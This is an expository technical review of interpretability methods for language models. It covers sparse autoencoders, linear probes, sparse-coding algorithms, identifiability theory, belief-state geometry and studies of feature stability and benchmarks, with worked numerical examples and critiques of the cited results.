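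Researchers who have the weights can avoid this problem by computing the gradient, the output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. Guo and colleagues multiply the planned edit by the gradient and average over prompts, which approximates the effect of a small edit. They compared this method with linear probes by setting single features to zero in four pairs of models and SAEs. Among features whose removal had an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probes in 17–35%. The probes may have done worse than chance because they read only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt.

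In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose the example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how common it is.

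A probe can also depend on parts of the model that hardly affect the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which components contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the generated text. Disabling the components that contributed only to the score made it collapse but almost never changed the text. The text changed every time when the components that contributed only to it were disabled, and the probe's score stayed nearly the same.

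## Experiments on data with known concepts

No one has a list of a language model's true concepts, so researchers test methods for recovering concepts on artificial activations. They make these activations by mixing concepts they have chosen, then compare a method's output with those concepts.

Failures on data with known concepts are more informative than successes. If the data satisfy a recovery theorem's assumptions and a method still misses the concepts, the method or its training is at fault. A method that succeeds may still fail on a real model, because the model's activations may not be sparse sums of directions.

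### Scoring recovery

The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). If $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ across a sample and $h_j$ the value of feature $j$, then for $m$ concepts

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{corr}(z_i,\, h_{\pi(i)})$$

where $\pi$ pairs each concept with a different feature. The score is 1 when the features match the concepts apart from order and scale.

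For example, suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.9 with "legal" and 0.3 with "formal", and another has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1. The two possible pairings average 0.5 and 0.55, so the MCC is 0.55. Both features correlate strongly with "legal", but only one can be paired with it.

A low MCC can mean that the dictionary's directions are wrong or that the encoder activates the wrong features. Researchers distinguish these cases by also measuring the cosine similarity between learned and true directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which MCC refers to this cosine similarity, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

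### New combinations of familiar concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generate data with known concepts, where each activation has $k$ active concepts with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A random matrix maps the strengths to an activation with fewer entries than there are concepts. The task is to predict whether the strength of concept 1 is above 0.5. Concept 1 occurs only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half in the main test. The second-half concepts also appear in training, but without concept 1, so only the combination is new.

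A small example shows why this is hard for a linear probe. Suppose three concepts have the directions (2, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and training pairs concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3. The only linear probe without training errors checks whether $z_1 - z_3/2$ is above 0.5. Subtracting $z_3/2$ causes no errors in training, because concept 3 is always absent when concept 1 is active. But if a new activation combines concepts 1 and 3, with $z_1 = 0.7$ and $z_3 = 0.6$, the probe computes 0.4 and gives the wrong answer. Its accuracy on this new pair is 75%. A sparse method could avoid the error, because (0.7, 0, 0.6) is the only non-negative code with at most two active concepts that produces this activation.

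To find such codes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, an algorithm that solves a separate problem for each activation:

$$\min_h\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |h_j|$$

Each step adjusts the whole code to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks every entry towards zero. An entry that reaches zero can become nonzero again in a later step.

An SAE encoder instead reuses one set of weights for all activations, which researchers call amortised inference. Suppose two concepts have strengths 1 and 0.5, and their unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.6. The activation's dot products with the two directions are 1.3 and 1.1, because each includes part of the other concept. FISTA corrects for this overlap and, with a small penalty, returns strengths close to 1 and 0.5. Matching pursuit, which one SAE design imitates, picks the feature with the largest dot product,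 subtracts its contribution and repeats. It returns 1.3 and 0.32, because it never revises its first estimate.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that an encoder with one linear layer and a nonlinearity can't in general match the best sparse code. In the three-concept example, a ReLU feature can equal $z_1$ whenever concept 1 is active only if its weights are perpendicular to the directions of both other concepts. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a feature with zero weights has a constant output, so it can't follow $z_1$.

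Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these methods:

- a linear probe trained on the activations with the true strengths as labels
- SAEs of four designs: ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit
- FISTA with the true dictionary, called the oracle
- dictionary learning, which alternates between finding codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary
- hybrids that run FISTA with an SAE's dictionary.

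The oracle's score rose sharply to nearly 1 once the activation had about $2k\ln(m/k)$ entries, which grows at the rate sparse-recovery theory predicts. For $m = 100$ concepts with $k = 10$ active, this is about 46 entries. The SAEs' scores stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 at every activation size.

More data didn't help the SAEs either. With 100 concepts and 47 entries, dictionary learning's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 activations. The ReLU and TopK SAEs' scores levelled off at 0.35–0.45, even with 100,000 activations, and JumpReLU's fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. On the new combinations, a classifier trained on the dictionary-learning codes was right 88% of the time, compared with 68% for the linear probe and less than 68% for all the SAEs.

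### Encoder or dictionary?

To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most designs this barely helped. The SAE's own codes and the FISTA codes both scored about 0.15–0.4, while dictionary learning scored 0.75–0.95. Varying the penalty $\lambda$ improved scores modestly at best. Correcting the lengths of the learned directions made no difference, so the directions themselves were wrong.

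TopK was an exception to the paper's general conclusion that the dictionary is the bottleneck. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 using TopK's dictionary. TopK's own codes scored less than half that in the experiment on training-set size, so the encoder seems to be the main problem here.

With 5,000 concepts, all the SAEs and dictionary learning failed. Their directions had cosine similarities of only 0.2–0.35 with the true ones. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 features when 10 concepts were active, and on average only one of the 120 was correct. With 10,000 concepts, dictionary learning scored about 0.3. The oracle, which was given the dictionary, could still recover the concepts well, although the paper reports its lowest score as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another.

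Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning doesn't scale, but their training sets may have been too small. They used 5,000 activations regardless of the number of concepts. With 10 concepts active at a time, each concept appears about 500 times when there are 100 concepts, but only about 10 times when there are 5,000. They tried other amounts of data only with 100 concepts.

In a later experiment with far more data, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026, *Beyond SAEs*) trained on a million activations, each with 768 entries. They planted 3,072 to 12,288 concepts, with about 60 active at a time. Their version of dictionary learning, ConSDL, finds a code with FISTA, then re-estimates the strengths of the active concepts without the sparsity penalty, which makes them too small. It also penalises similar directions that are active together. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and codes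 almost perfectly in all 16 settings, even when some concepts were much rarer than others. The amount of data and the algorithm both changed, so it is unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

Choi and colleagues also repeated the encoder swap. The table gives their results for a ReLU SAE when all concepts were equally common.

| Concepts | Cosine similarity to true directions | MCC with SAE encoder | MCC with FISTA |
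|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Replacing the encoder can help only when the dictionary is good, in which case the encoder causes most of the error. This reconciles the TopK exception with the other results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, and shows that ordinary SAEs can recover planted concepts under favourable conditions.

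Some planted tests may be too hard for any method. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 concepts in activations with 100 entries, with 20 concepts active at a time. Their SAEs explained most of the variance but found few of the true directions. For this case, the formula $2k\ln(m/k)$ gives about 203 as the number of entries needed to recover the codes. If the constant 2 holds at this size, even the true dictionary would not be enough to recover them reliably. The directions were still learnable in one version of the test, where TopK found nearly all of them.

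Most planted concepts are also simpler than those in language, because they occur independently and have random directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes correlations and hierarchies among its 16,384 concepts. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the benchmark's activations better than other SAEs, apparently by exploiting interference between overlapping directions, but they did not learn the true concepts. A more powerful encoder can therefore improve reconstruction without improving recovery of the concepts.

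Planted data can also test whether stability is a useful sign of recovery. Across the methods and settings that Choi and colleagues tried, agreement between training runs correlated with recovery at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. ConSDL's runs agreed less on activations from four small real models than on planted data. This may be because the real activations contain more concepts, or concepts that don't correspond to single directions.

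### Sparse coding on Pythia and Gemma

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on real activations, where they could measure only how well a classifier predicted labels from the codes. They used eight text-classification datasets, covering topics such as news categories, professions and review sentiment.

On Pythia-70M, with 2,048 directions, average accuracy was 92.38% for dictionary learning and 92.21% for both the SAE and a probe on the raw activations, a difference of about 14 of the 8,000 test texts. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 directions, average accuracy was 95.79% for dictionary learning, 95.62% for the raw activations and 94.63% for a TopK SAE. Dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six.

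These results show that coding each activation separately is practical with dictionaries of this size. They don't show that it recovers the models' concepts, since raw activations did almost as well without decomposition. They also don't test new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations.

### Belief states

Researchers can plant concepts in the process that generates the training text, rather than in artificial activations. They then train a transformer on that text and look for the concepts in its activations.

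A hidden Markov model generates text by moving between hidden states and emitting a token at each move. An observer who knows the process but can't see its state can still calculate a probability for each state. This list of probabilities is the belief state, $\eta$. If $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, then seeing $x$ changes the belief to

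$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

For example, suppose a process repeats the cycle 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 assigns probability 2/3 to it being the fixed 1 and 1/3 to it being the random bit. If the next token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, because a 0 always follows the random bit. The token after that will therefore be 0.

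Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token. In this process, 0 and 1 are equally likely after either "01" or "10". But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence began with "01", and has a 1/4 chance of being 0 if it began with "10". A predictor that merges the two beliefs will predict later tokens less accurately.

This suggests that a well-trained model's activations should distinguish all the belief states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested the stronger hypothesis that a linear map can turn activations into beliefs. The theory doesn't require linearity, and someone has hand-built a transformer that solves one of the tasks without representing the beliefs linearly.

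Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, then fitted a linear regression with a constant term from its 64-dimensional final activations to the true beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The error fell as the transformer trained. It was similar when they fitted the regression on 20% of the activations and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the activations, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

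Shuffling tests whether the regression is flexible enough to fit any target. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same control because a good score on held-out data doesn't rule this out by itself. But even with this control, the regression could compute the beliefs from other information. In Mess3, it could use the next-token probabilities, because an invertible linear map connects them to the beliefs.

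Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between true beliefs with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. No single layer contained this geometry, so they combined activations from all layers. This also gave the regression more inputs, which makes a close fit easier.

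*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that influence each other. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

### Constrained updates

The formula for belief states processes tokens one after another, while attention combines all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 gets around this. After attention, its activations formed a fractal, but not the one that the belief formula predicts. They matched a simpler rule, in which each earlier token $x_s$ makes a separate correction to the initial probabilities of the current state $S_t$:

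$$\Pr(S_t) + \sum_{s\le t}\big[\Pr(S_t \mid x_s) - \Pr(S_t)\big]$$

For Mess3, the correction from a token is multiplied by $1 - 3x$ for each position further back, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. At $x = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, so a token three positions back has about 17% of the weight of the current one.

Adding separate corrections gives a different answer from updating the belief step by step. If $x = 0.15$ and each state emits its preferred token 60% of the time, then after two copies of one token, the step-by-step update gives that token's state a probability of 0.735, and the sum gives 0.747. After a long run of that token, the step-by-step update gives 0.82 and the sum gives 0.93. The multilayer perceptron that follows attention then transforms the geometry produced by the sum into the full belief geometry. The full geometry that Shai and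 colleagues found therefore appears at the end of a calculation, and activations from the middle of a layer can look quite different.

The rule also predicts that the model needs a second attention head when $x$ is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, so corrections alternate in sign, and a single head can't both add and subtract because attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head did learn the wrong geometry in this case, and adding a second head fixed it.

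Piotrowski and colleagues judged the fit by comparing the predicted shapes with the first principal components of the activations, and the predicted attention weights with the learned ones. This avoids fitting a regression to the expected result, but much of the comparison is visual and has no numerical baseline. The predicted shapes matched best when the preferred token had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the deviations grew outside that range. The theory also gave the wrong sign for the token embeddings at the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues couldn't explain why.

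### Belief states in language models

These transformers were trained only on the planted process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead prompted six ordinary open language models with 20,000-token sequences of the letters F, Q and V, generated by hidden Markov models. They used 40 processes, most of them newly designed. For each prompt, they fitted a regression on 1,000 late positions and tested it on 4,000 others. The best layer's $R^2$ was between 0.83 and 0.99.

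They compared this with more demanding baselines than shuffling. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. Activations from sequences in which each token depended on at most the previous one also predicted beliefs surprisingly well, although usually less well than those from the full process. Much of a high $R^2$ can come from information about recent tokens, so the difference from the baseline is better evidence than the score itself.

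Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with the points for a different belief. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect. Since next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, the edit may have worked only by changing those probabilities. The team chose the processes because the models could predict them well, and some other parameter settings showed no advantage over the short-memory sequences.

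*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides an eight-state process in text that is more realistic than a random sequence of three letters, and trains a model on it. The best layer predicted the beliefs about the hidden state with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The most probable state under the fitted beliefs was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. A control model had a low $R^2$ but still identified the state more often than chance, so accuracy at identifying the current state is weak evidence that a model represents the full belief.

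## Tests on trained language models

Researchers measure the stability of an SAE by training it again from different random initial weights and comparing the two results. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this in 2025 and found that SAEs trained on the same model and the same data can learn substantially different features. Researchers have since studied which features differ and why, and whether more data or a different design improves stability.

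### Features that reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations of one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if in at most 5%.

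About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. These percentages depend on the threshold, and a cosine similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

Unlike most claims about SAEs, a claim about how often a feature reappears when an SAE is retrained from new starting weights can have a statistical guarantee whose assumptions the researcher controls. If the starting weights are drawn independently, the number of reappearances follows a binomial distribution. Suppose a researcher picks a feature, trains five more SAEs and finds it in all of them. The researcher can then be 95% confident that the probability of reappearance is above about 0.55, because 0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05. Showing that the probability is above 0.95 would take 59 additional SAEs, all containing the feature. The guarantee doesn't extend to SAEs trained on new text.

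Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. To offset the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. A researcher who keeps only stable features therefore loses little accuracy overall, but may lose a rare concept that matters for a particular question.

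Unstable features seem to reflect different runs dividing the same region of activation space in different ways, rather than noise. The directions of the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the number of activation entries, compared with 80% for stable features. The leading singular directions of one run's unstable features also approximated those of other runs well. Some overlap would occur by chance, since a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of any direction's squared length.

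Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show how this could happen. They planted 100 directions in activations with 32 entries, with eight active at a time. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and reappeared in nearly every run, while the other 20 lay in a single plane and reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This fits the uniqueness theorem for sparse codes, which requires a spark above 16 when eight concepts are active. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark here is at most 3. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the mechanism explains all of those in GPT-2.

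The share of unstable features also depends on the SAE's design. JumpReLU SAEs with about 93 active features and TopK SAEs with 80 both explained 90% of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU features were unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK features. ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on total strength had almost no unstable features, although they explained less of the variance. As the number of training tokens rose from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share for TopK SAEs fell and then levelled off near 8%.

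When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but the feature descriptions could still score well on automated interpretability. Stability is therefore better evidence than a plausible description that a feature reflects something the model learned.

### How much data an SAE needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They ran this comparison on Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They paired each SAE's features one to one with the reference SAE's features, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

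BatchTopK SAEs limit the number of active features across a batch of tokens. For those trained on Gemma-2-2B, the shared portion rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction improved much less because it was already good. In one ReLU setting, the SAE preserved 99.3% of the language model's predictive performance with 5 million activations and 99.5% with 500 million, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. A researcher who monitors only reconstruction could therefore stop training long before the features stabilize.

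These figures are hard to compare with those for GPT-2. The main comparison doesn't include two SAEs trained on 500 million activations with different seeds, so there is no ceiling against which to judge the 29%. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same position in both SAEs. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights, which would make matches more likely.

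The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation once. These statements can't both be true, because one pass in batches of 2,048 takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million. If the runs with fewer activations were shorter, some of their features may have differed because training stopped early.

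The paper also proves that, as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. One assumption of the proof is that all optimal SAEs have the same features, up to order. If so, more data removes sampling error, but the theorem does not show that the assumption holds. It is unlikely to hold for some of the ReLU SAEs. In the least sparse setting, about 1,290 features were active at once, which is above the limit for unique codes of 1,152, half the number of entries in the activations.

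### A stable dictionary can have unstable codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues prove that codes can be unstable even when the dictionary is stable, so matching directions alone do not establish stability.

A small version of their construction has four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also, up to rounding, 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both combinations use two active features and have no reconstruction error. Two training runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries and still assign different features to every text.

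The restricted isometry property (RIP) would exclude such a dictionary, but it must hold for every possible combination of features. For an SAE with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, a researcher would have to check about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 features. Nelson and colleagues use an approximate RIP, which only has to hold for combinations that occur. They take the features active in either of two texts and check whether the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every code that uses only those features.

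Their main theorem compares two SAEs that both satisfy this condition. It also requires the following:

- Each feature is sometimes the only one that two texts have in common.
- For each set of features that are active together, their strengths vary over a region with positive volume.
- The reconstruction error stays below a limit for every text.

The dictionaries and codes then agree up to order, sign and an error that shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error.

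The proof compares the 40-dimensional subspaces spanned by sets of 40 active features in each SAE. If both SAEs accurately reconstruct the same varied activations, a subspace in one must nearly coincide with a subspace in the other. Two subspaces that share a single feature intersect along that feature's direction. The matching subspaces in the second SAE must intersect along nearly the same line, which identifies the feature's counterpart. The approximate RIP ensures that the subspaces meet at an angle well above zero, so a small error cannot move the intersection far.

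Concept hierarchies violate the first requirement because any two texts that share the concept "jazz" also share "music". The same problem arises for the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues.

Nelson and colleagues corrected the requirement about varied strengths after a conference had accepted the paper. With help from GPT-6 Astra, they translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and found that their original assumption was too weak. It guaranteed enough varied codes for each set of features in the first SAE, but the proof also needs the texts with those codes to share a single set of features in the second. The new assumption fixes this. Lean now verifies the main argument, but the step from the new assumption to the varied codes still has only a conventional proof.

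### From synthetic data to Pythia

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK design to make an SAE meet these conditions. AbsTopK keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. A regulariser then penalises dictionaries that violate the approximate RIP. Finally, a multistep encoder revises the code five times instead of computing it in a single step.

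They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either. They also replaced each SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that adds one feature at a time and re-estimates all the strengths after each addition. The table shows results for synthetic data with random directions and for Pythia-160M. All the activations had 768 entries.

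| Method | Overlap, synthetic | Overlap, Pythia | Overlap with solver, Pythia | Similarity of dictionaries, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| AbsTopK and regulariser | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Full method | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |

On synthetic data, the full method gave nearly the same active features in every run. On Pythia, it was slightly less consistent between runs than the standard SAE. With 40 features active in each code, an overlap of 0.375 means two runs share about 22 of them. The full method had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so Nelson and colleagues attribute its instability to the difficulty of training rather than to an inflexible encoder.

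The regulariser raised the solver's overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, which suggests that the dictionary had become better suited to sparse coding. But it lowered the overlap of the SAE's own codes from 0.631 to 0.526. AbsTopK alone was the most stable version on Pythia. On DINOv2, an image model, the regulariser raised the SAE's overlap from 0.524 to 0.585, so its effect depends on the activations.

Overlap also counts weak and strong features equally. When Nelson and colleagues measured the distance between the two codes relative to their length, the full method did better than the standard SAE, at 0.297 against 0.492. The features on which the full method's runs disagree may therefore be mostly weak ones. AbsTopK again did best, at 0.212.

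The results differ from those on synthetic data partly because of how the researchers generated that data. Their planted concepts had both positive and negative strengths, but a TopK SAE allows only positive ones, so it would need two features for each concept. This disadvantage may be smaller on real activations.

### Whether Pythia meets the theorem's conditions

Nelson and colleagues measured how closely their dictionaries satisfied the approximate RIP. For a set of features, they computed the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between the features' directions. These eigenvalues would all be 1 if the directions were perpendicular, and the score is their average squared difference from 1. On Pythia, the regulariser lowered the score from 0.183 to 0.114. Sets of 80 random directions with 768 entries each would score about 0.10, so the regularised dictionary is almost as well spread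 as a random one.

However, the theorem depends on the worst eigenvalue, not the average. An eigenvalue of zero means that the 80 directions are linearly dependent, but it adds only about 0.013 to the score, so a score of 0.114 doesn't rule out linear dependence. Nelson and colleagues also computed the score from the 80 largest entries of one text's code before sparsification, as a proxy for pairs of texts, which would have taken more compute.

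The limit on the reconstruction error is a clearer problem. The theorem requires

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error, $\delta$ is the constant in the approximate RIP, and $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. The number $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. If activations have length 1 and $k$ is 40, the right side is at most about 0.0066, even with perfect values of the other constants. An SAE would have to explain roughly 99.996% of each activation's squared length to meet this limit.

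The full method's mean squared error on Pythia was 0.148, which corresponds to an error of length 0.38, almost 60 times the limit. Even on synthetic data, the squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a length of about 0.03, which is still above the limit. The theorem therefore does not cover the successful experimental result, an overlap of 0.997. The constants in the proof are probably far from the best possible, so a sharper theorem might cover this result. The current theorem still helps identify what to improve, but it gives no guarantee for any of the SAEs in this study.

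### Stability and benchmark scores

A stable feature is not necessarily useful. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, measures several kinds of usefulness. Sparse probing tests whether a few features can predict a labelled concept. Other tests delete features that seem to represent a concept and check whether a classifier stops relying on that concept without losing other information.

On Pythia, the four designs from Nelson and colleagues scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on sparse probing, although their overlaps were very different. In a test of removing a misleading correlation, the standard SAE scored 0.381 and the full method 0.293. The full method better preserved the language model's predictions. The differences are small and reported without error margins, but they are no evidence that stability improves every other property.

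The results from Ghosh and colleagues support the same conclusion. Sparse-probing scores with a single feature were broadly similar across training budgets, and scores on most intervention tests did not improve steadily with more data. Automated interpretability scores could even improve when the training data became less representative. In 79% of comparisons, SAEs trained on widely separated activations scored higher than those trained on random ones. That selection favoured unusually long activation vectors, and the SAEs reconstructed ordinary ones less well.

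Sparse probing alone doesn't show that an SAE is worth training, because a probe on the raw activations may do about as well. This happened in the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

### Regions instead of directions

An SAE looks for directions that have the same meaning throughout activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead describe the space as a collection of overlapping clouds. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, models the distribution of activations as

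$$p(y) = \sum_{j} \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(y \mid \mu_j,\; W_jW_j^\top + \Psi)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian density, $\pi_j$ is the weight of cloud $j$ and $\mu_j$ its centre. The ten columns of $W_j$ are the main directions in which activations vary around that centre, and $\Psi$ is independent noise in each entry. One cloud might cover film genres, with variation inside it that separates fantasy from crime.

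Rotating the coordinates within a cloud leaves the distribution unchanged, as with standard Gaussian concepts, so the data can determine the cloud's subspace but not the individual directions within it. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the subspace as a whole.

Tests of the method used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a benchmark for locating variables inside a model. In one task, a researcher replaces the part of an activation that is supposed to encode a place's continent. The model should then change its answer about the continent but not about the language. Another task concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

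Averaged over the eight combinations of task and model, the mixture scored 72%, principal component analysis 65% and SAEs 63%. A learned mask that selects components without first decomposing the activations scored 69%. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn a rotation of the activations, scored highest at 77%. Its largest advantage over the mixture was on multiple-choice questions, where it scored 92% on both models, compared with 80% and 71% for the mixture.

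The mixture and the SAEs both learn their components without labels, but the benchmark then trains a mask on labelled examples to select the relevant ones. The comparison therefore shows how well components learned beforehand can express a named variable. The mixture came close to the supervised method on attributes of places, and beat it for continents on both models.

Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of the mixture's decomposition was interpretable, weighted by size, compared with 29% for SAEs. This comparison is less reliable because the two numbers come from different procedures. People judged whether the mixture placed an activation among similar examples, while a language model judged whether existing descriptions of SAE features fitted the text. The mixture's score also depends on far fewer judgements, because the mixture splits an activation into about two parts while an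 SAE uses many.

### Concepts with several values

Most probes and steering vectors treat a concept as present or absent, but a concept such as "animals" has many values, and a good representation should cover all of them. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing this coverage. It uses each method being tested to find a region of activation space for a concept, samples points from the region, and moves the model's activations towards those points as the model answers unrelated prompts. The final score, from 0 to 2, combines whether the text mentions the concept, is fluent and follows the prompt with how varied the mentioned values are.

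For example, a method for "animals" that always makes the model write about dogs would get a high score for mentioning the concept and a low score for variety. The table shows the final scores for days of the week.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.86 | 1.86 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| Linear probe | 1.77 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.79 |
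| Principal component analysis | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Single direction from class means | 1.12 | 1.39 | 0.55 | 1.33 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.34 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| SAE | 0.61 | 1.40 | 0.54 | 1.31 |

The linear probe and principal component analysis performed almost equally well, and both did much better than SAEs. On the three larger models, asking for the concept worked better than either. A curve fitted through the average activations for the seven days did best on Gemma-3-27B, at 1.93, but this approach needs concepts whose values have a natural order.

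The starting point for sampling explains much of the difference between methods. Suppose activations for animals centre on (10, 0) and differ between species in the second entry. Sampling along (0, 1) from the origin never reaches these activations, even though the direction is correct. Appapogu and colleagues started from the concept's average activation for the probe and principal component analysis, but from the origin for SAEs and single directions.

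When the probe and principal component analysis were also made to start from the origin, their scores fell sharply. On Gemma-3-1B, random points around the concept's average, with no learned directions, scored 1.39 across all concepts, compared with 0.99 for SAEs. Random points did much worse on the other models, so the directions matter there as well as the starting point. SAEs may have found useful directions that this procedure cannot use.

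Principal component analysis had another advantage because Appapogu and colleagues applied it only to activations from sentences that GPT-5 had written about the concept. It did not require labels for which day each sentence was about, but someone first had to name the concept and collect examples. The SAEs and mixtures learned from general text, and the researchers used labels only to choose among their components.

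### When labels are worth the cost

Researchers can now easily get labels for a concept they can name, because a language model can write hundreds of examples. Training a linear probe also takes little computation. It needs one set of activations, while the full method of Nelson and colleagues took about five hours and 512 million activations for Pythia-160M. An SAE can be worth the extra computation if researchers reuse it for many concepts, but they still need labels to decide which features belong to each one.

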